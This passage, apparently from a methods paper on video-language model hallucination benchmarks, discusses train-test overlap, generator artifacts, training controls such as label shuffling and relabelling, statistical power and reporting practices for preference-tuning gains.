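| VidHalluc, order of events only | 78.5 → 80.0 | 82.7 → 90.5 | 39.3 → 88.8 |
| VideoHallu (generated videos) | 35.1 → 37.9 | 38.2 → 39.3 | 26.5 → 25.7 |
| VideoHallucer | 52.6 → 54.6 | 54.1 → 55.7 | 54.6 → 58.9 |

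The models may have learned the question formats as well as the actions. On CounterVid's held-out set, the two Qwen models gained about 12 points on average across the fixed-answer formats, which the training also used. They gained only 1 to 2 points on free-form questions about the same kinds of video, although these questions may be harder to improve on.

InternVL3's 49.5-point gain on VidHalluc also looks partly like a format effect. The model started about 40 points behind the Qwen models and finished level with the better one. Its accuracy at listing CounterVid's actions in order rose from 13.2% to 61.3%. A model that had trouble giving ordered answers could improve on both tests by learning to give them. Training on the answer pairs alone already raised the VidHalluc score to 83.5%.

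Whether a benchmark of generated videos is independent of such a model depends on the generator. CounterVid and VidPair-Halluc both use Wan2.2, so a model tuned on one and tested on the other would get different videos from the same generator. In the grid, a shared generator counts as a shared corpus.

A generator's mistakes can carry over just as a captioner's can. Ten reviewers checked each of 300 CounterVid examples and judged 5.4% of the labels wrong and 6.8% ambiguous. The most common problem was that the action didn't happen. In one clip, someone is supposed to slide a sheet of graph paper, but the paper stays still. A model trained on many such clips might learn to report sliding when nothing moves. A test made with the same generator and unchecked labels would mark that error correct.

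Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the look of generated video was not the main cause of CounterVid's gains. VideoHallu also consists of generated videos, but its average gain across the three models was about 1 point, the smallest of the four outside benchmarks. CounterVid also trained PaMi-VDPO once with real clips as the correct videos and once with generated ones, and scores on the held-out questions differed by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. But VideoHallu is mainly about physics and common sense, and neither comparison rules out mistakes specific to Wan2.2 as a cause. CounterVid acknowledges that visual flaws could provide shortcuts, and it does not test another video generator.

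To test for overlap, researchers could build two versions of the same preference set, each with a different video generator, tune a copy of the model on each version, and test both copies on videos from both generators and on real footage. If each copy did best on videos from its own generator, the difference would measure what the model had learned about that generator. Equal gains on all three kinds of video would be good evidence of a more general improvement.

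A generated test can still overlap with real training videos if its opening frames come from real clips, as CounterVid's do, so researchers have to trace those clips too. PairFlow avoids this by generating its opening frames from text.

### Controls that change the training

Changing the test shows where a gain appears. Changing the training data can show which part of the data produced it.

**Removing the overlapping pairs.** Researchers can retrain the model without the overlapping pairs and compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen other pairs. Suppose tuning on 7,000 pairs gives a gain of 9 points. Without the 700 overlapping pairs the gain is 6, and without 700 random pairs it is 8.5. The overlap then accounts for about 2.5 points of the drop, and the smaller training set for 0.5. The random pairs should come from the same corpora and have the same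 mix of question types. Otherwise, the results could also differ because one model lost most of its sports questions. Several random removals are better than one, since training results vary.

**Fine-tuning on the chosen replies** keeps the videos, questions and better answers but drops the comparison with a worse answer. If it produces nearly the whole gain, the model probably learned from the videos or the wording of the answers, and the preference labels added little. The result is less informative when the model wrote the chosen replies itself, as in LLaVA-Hound, because it could already produce them.

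Zhong and colleagues used a similar control for their memory module, which isn't a preference method. They fine-tuned the same model on the same filtered videos and questions, with almost the same number of trainable weights. This fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 51.2%, while the memory module raised it to 53.5%, so exposure to the training data can't explain that gain. CounterVid's fine-tuning control is less direct because it used captions of the original real clips instead of the chosen replies. It changed the held-out scores by −0.7 to +1.6 points.

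**Shuffling the labels** tests whether a gain from tuning depends on them. Researchers swap the chosen and rejected replies in a random half of the pairs. The model receives the same videos and text, but the labels no longer indicate which reply is better. At the first DPO update, swapping a share $q$ of the pairs multiplies the average gradient by $1-2q$, which is zero when half are swapped. Any gain that remains must come from something other than the labels, such as adapting to the footage. Swapping a quarter of the pairs halves the initial gradient and can show whether the gain shrinks gradually.

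Shuffling the labels can't separate accuracy from a judge's taste, because it removes both. If ChatGPT had always marked the longer reply as chosen, shuffling would remove that pattern too. It would help to also train a version with the longer reply always labeled as chosen. If that version gains nearly as much as the original, length may explain most of the improvement.

Researchers can relabel the pairs by having another judge grade the same replies, or by having another captioner describe the same videos and the original judge grade the replies against the new captions. They should change either the judge or the captioner, not both at once, and they have to account for the fact that the new labels may be better or worse than the old ones. With two judges, they can tune one copy of the model on each judge's labels and have both judges score both copies.

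Suppose the copy tuned on judge A's labels gains 10 points when A scores it and 6 when B does, while the copy tuned on B's labels gains 6 from A and 10 from B. Each copy gains 4 more points from its own judge than from the other, as we would expect if shared preferences were raising the scores. If B's labels were just more accurate, the copy tuned on them should gain more than the other copy from both judges.

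The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gain.

| Control | More faithful replies | Familiar videos | Captioner's habits | Judge's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlapping pairs | Same gain as with random removal | Smaller gain than with random removal | Same gain as with random removal | Same gain as with random removal |
| Fine-tune on chosen replies only | Some of the gain | Most of the gain | Most of it, if the captioner wrote the replies | Some of the gain |
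| Shuffle the labels | No gain | Some gain may remain | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Relabel with another captioner | Similar gain with any references | Little change | Smaller gain with the old captioner's references | Little change |
| Relabel with another judge | Similar gain with any scorer | Little change | Little change if both judges read the same captions | Smaller gain with the old judge |

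A real result will probably be a mixture. A smaller gain after relabelling could also mean that the new labels were worse, so the controls are most useful alongside tests in which people wrote the references and scored the replies.

### How many questions are needed

Many benchmarks are too small to detect a moderate effect of overlap. Suppose a test has 200 questions about overlapping videos and 800 about disjoint ones. For each question, the change after tuning is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. If one answer in five changes, the variance of this number is about 0.2, as long as the gain is small. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is then

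$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{200}+\frac{0.2}{800}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 10 points. If overlap added 5 points to the gain on familiar videos, this test would detect it only about 29% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that overlap had no effect.

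Adding more disjoint questions doesn't help much. Even with an unlimited number of them, having only 200 overlapping questions would keep the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 9 points. Splitting the same 1,000 questions equally between the overlapping and disjoint groups would reduce it to 8 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,250 questions in each group.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, which is rarely true when several are about the same video. If a model was tuned on the bicycle clip, it may improve on all ten questions about it. Counting these improvements as ten separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

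With $m$ questions per video and a correlation of $\rho$ between their changes, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. MoHallBench averages 3.58 questions per clip. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the standard error in the example would rise from 3.5 to 4.4 points, and the detectable difference from 10 to 12 points. With ten questions per video, the detectable difference would be almost 17 points. Some of MoHallBench's similar-looking clips come from the same source video, so grouping by clip would not account for all of the correlation.

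The simplest solution is to resample whole videos. A program randomly draws, with replacement, as many original videos as the test contains. It keeps all the questions for each one, recalculates the two gains and subtracts them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. Xie and colleagues used this method with 10,000 repetitions for their 108-video benchmark. Zhong and colleagues resampled individual questions for their category results, which probably makes those intervals too narrow where questions share a video.

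VERHallu is an extreme case. Its 7,676 questions come from 574 clips, which come from only 16 episodes and films. If a model was trained on only some of these, the number of independent data points is closer to 16 than to 7,676.

These designs don't account for differences between training runs. If researchers train one model without the overlapping pairs and another without randomly chosen pairs, the gap between their scores may partly reflect the random order of the training data. They should repeat each version with several random seeds and report the spread.

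### What to report, and a cheaper version

A paper that reports fewer hallucinations after preference tuning should include at least the following:

- the exact versions of the models that captioned the videos, wrote the questions, labelled the pairs and scored the test
- the original identifier of every training and test video, the method used to find matches, and the number of videos removed
- scores before and after tuning with the same frames, prompts and scoring, given separately for overlapping and disjoint videos
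- the number of questions and original videos in each group, with confidence intervals that resample videos
- at least one score from people, a fixed rule or a judge from another model family
- the share of "yes" answers, the average reply length and the number of invalid replies before and after tuning
- the data used to choose settings, and the number of training runs
- the saved replies, so that others can rescore them
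- any training stage whose data the developers could not check.

A small group can test for a real gain without training anything, by comparing a public model from before and after tuning on 400 videos that have no known match in the published training data. Each version answers one question per video, and people who don't know which version wrote each reply mark all 800 replies against the videos. At a minute per reply, marking would take about 13 hours, plus time for a second person to check a sample. If one answer in five changes, the test can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. Scoring the same replies with the original judge would show whether the gain is larger under its scores than under the human marks.

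If some retraining is feasible, the best control depends on the suspected problem. For a preference set that shares many uploaded videos with the test, the control is to retrain twice, once without the overlapping pairs and once without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. For a set like LLaVA-Hound's, where the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the test, it would be more informative to relabel the pairs with another judge and retrain.

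Even the full design can't rule out every effect of earlier training when the starting model's data are undisclosed. The model may have been trained on some of the supposedly disjoint videos, and tuning may make it more likely to use what it memorized. This could raise the gain in all eight conditions, including the one with no apparent overlap. The training-side controls don't solve this, because every version starts from the same model.

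Testing on footage filmed after the starting model's release would rule out memory of the test videos. The model could still have trained on similar footage, the same question formats or text from the same captioner, and tuning could bring out habits learned from these. A gain on new footage would be good evidence that the tuned model does better on videos it has never seen. It would not show how much of an earlier gain on VideoHallucer or EventHallusion came from videos the starting model had already trained on.
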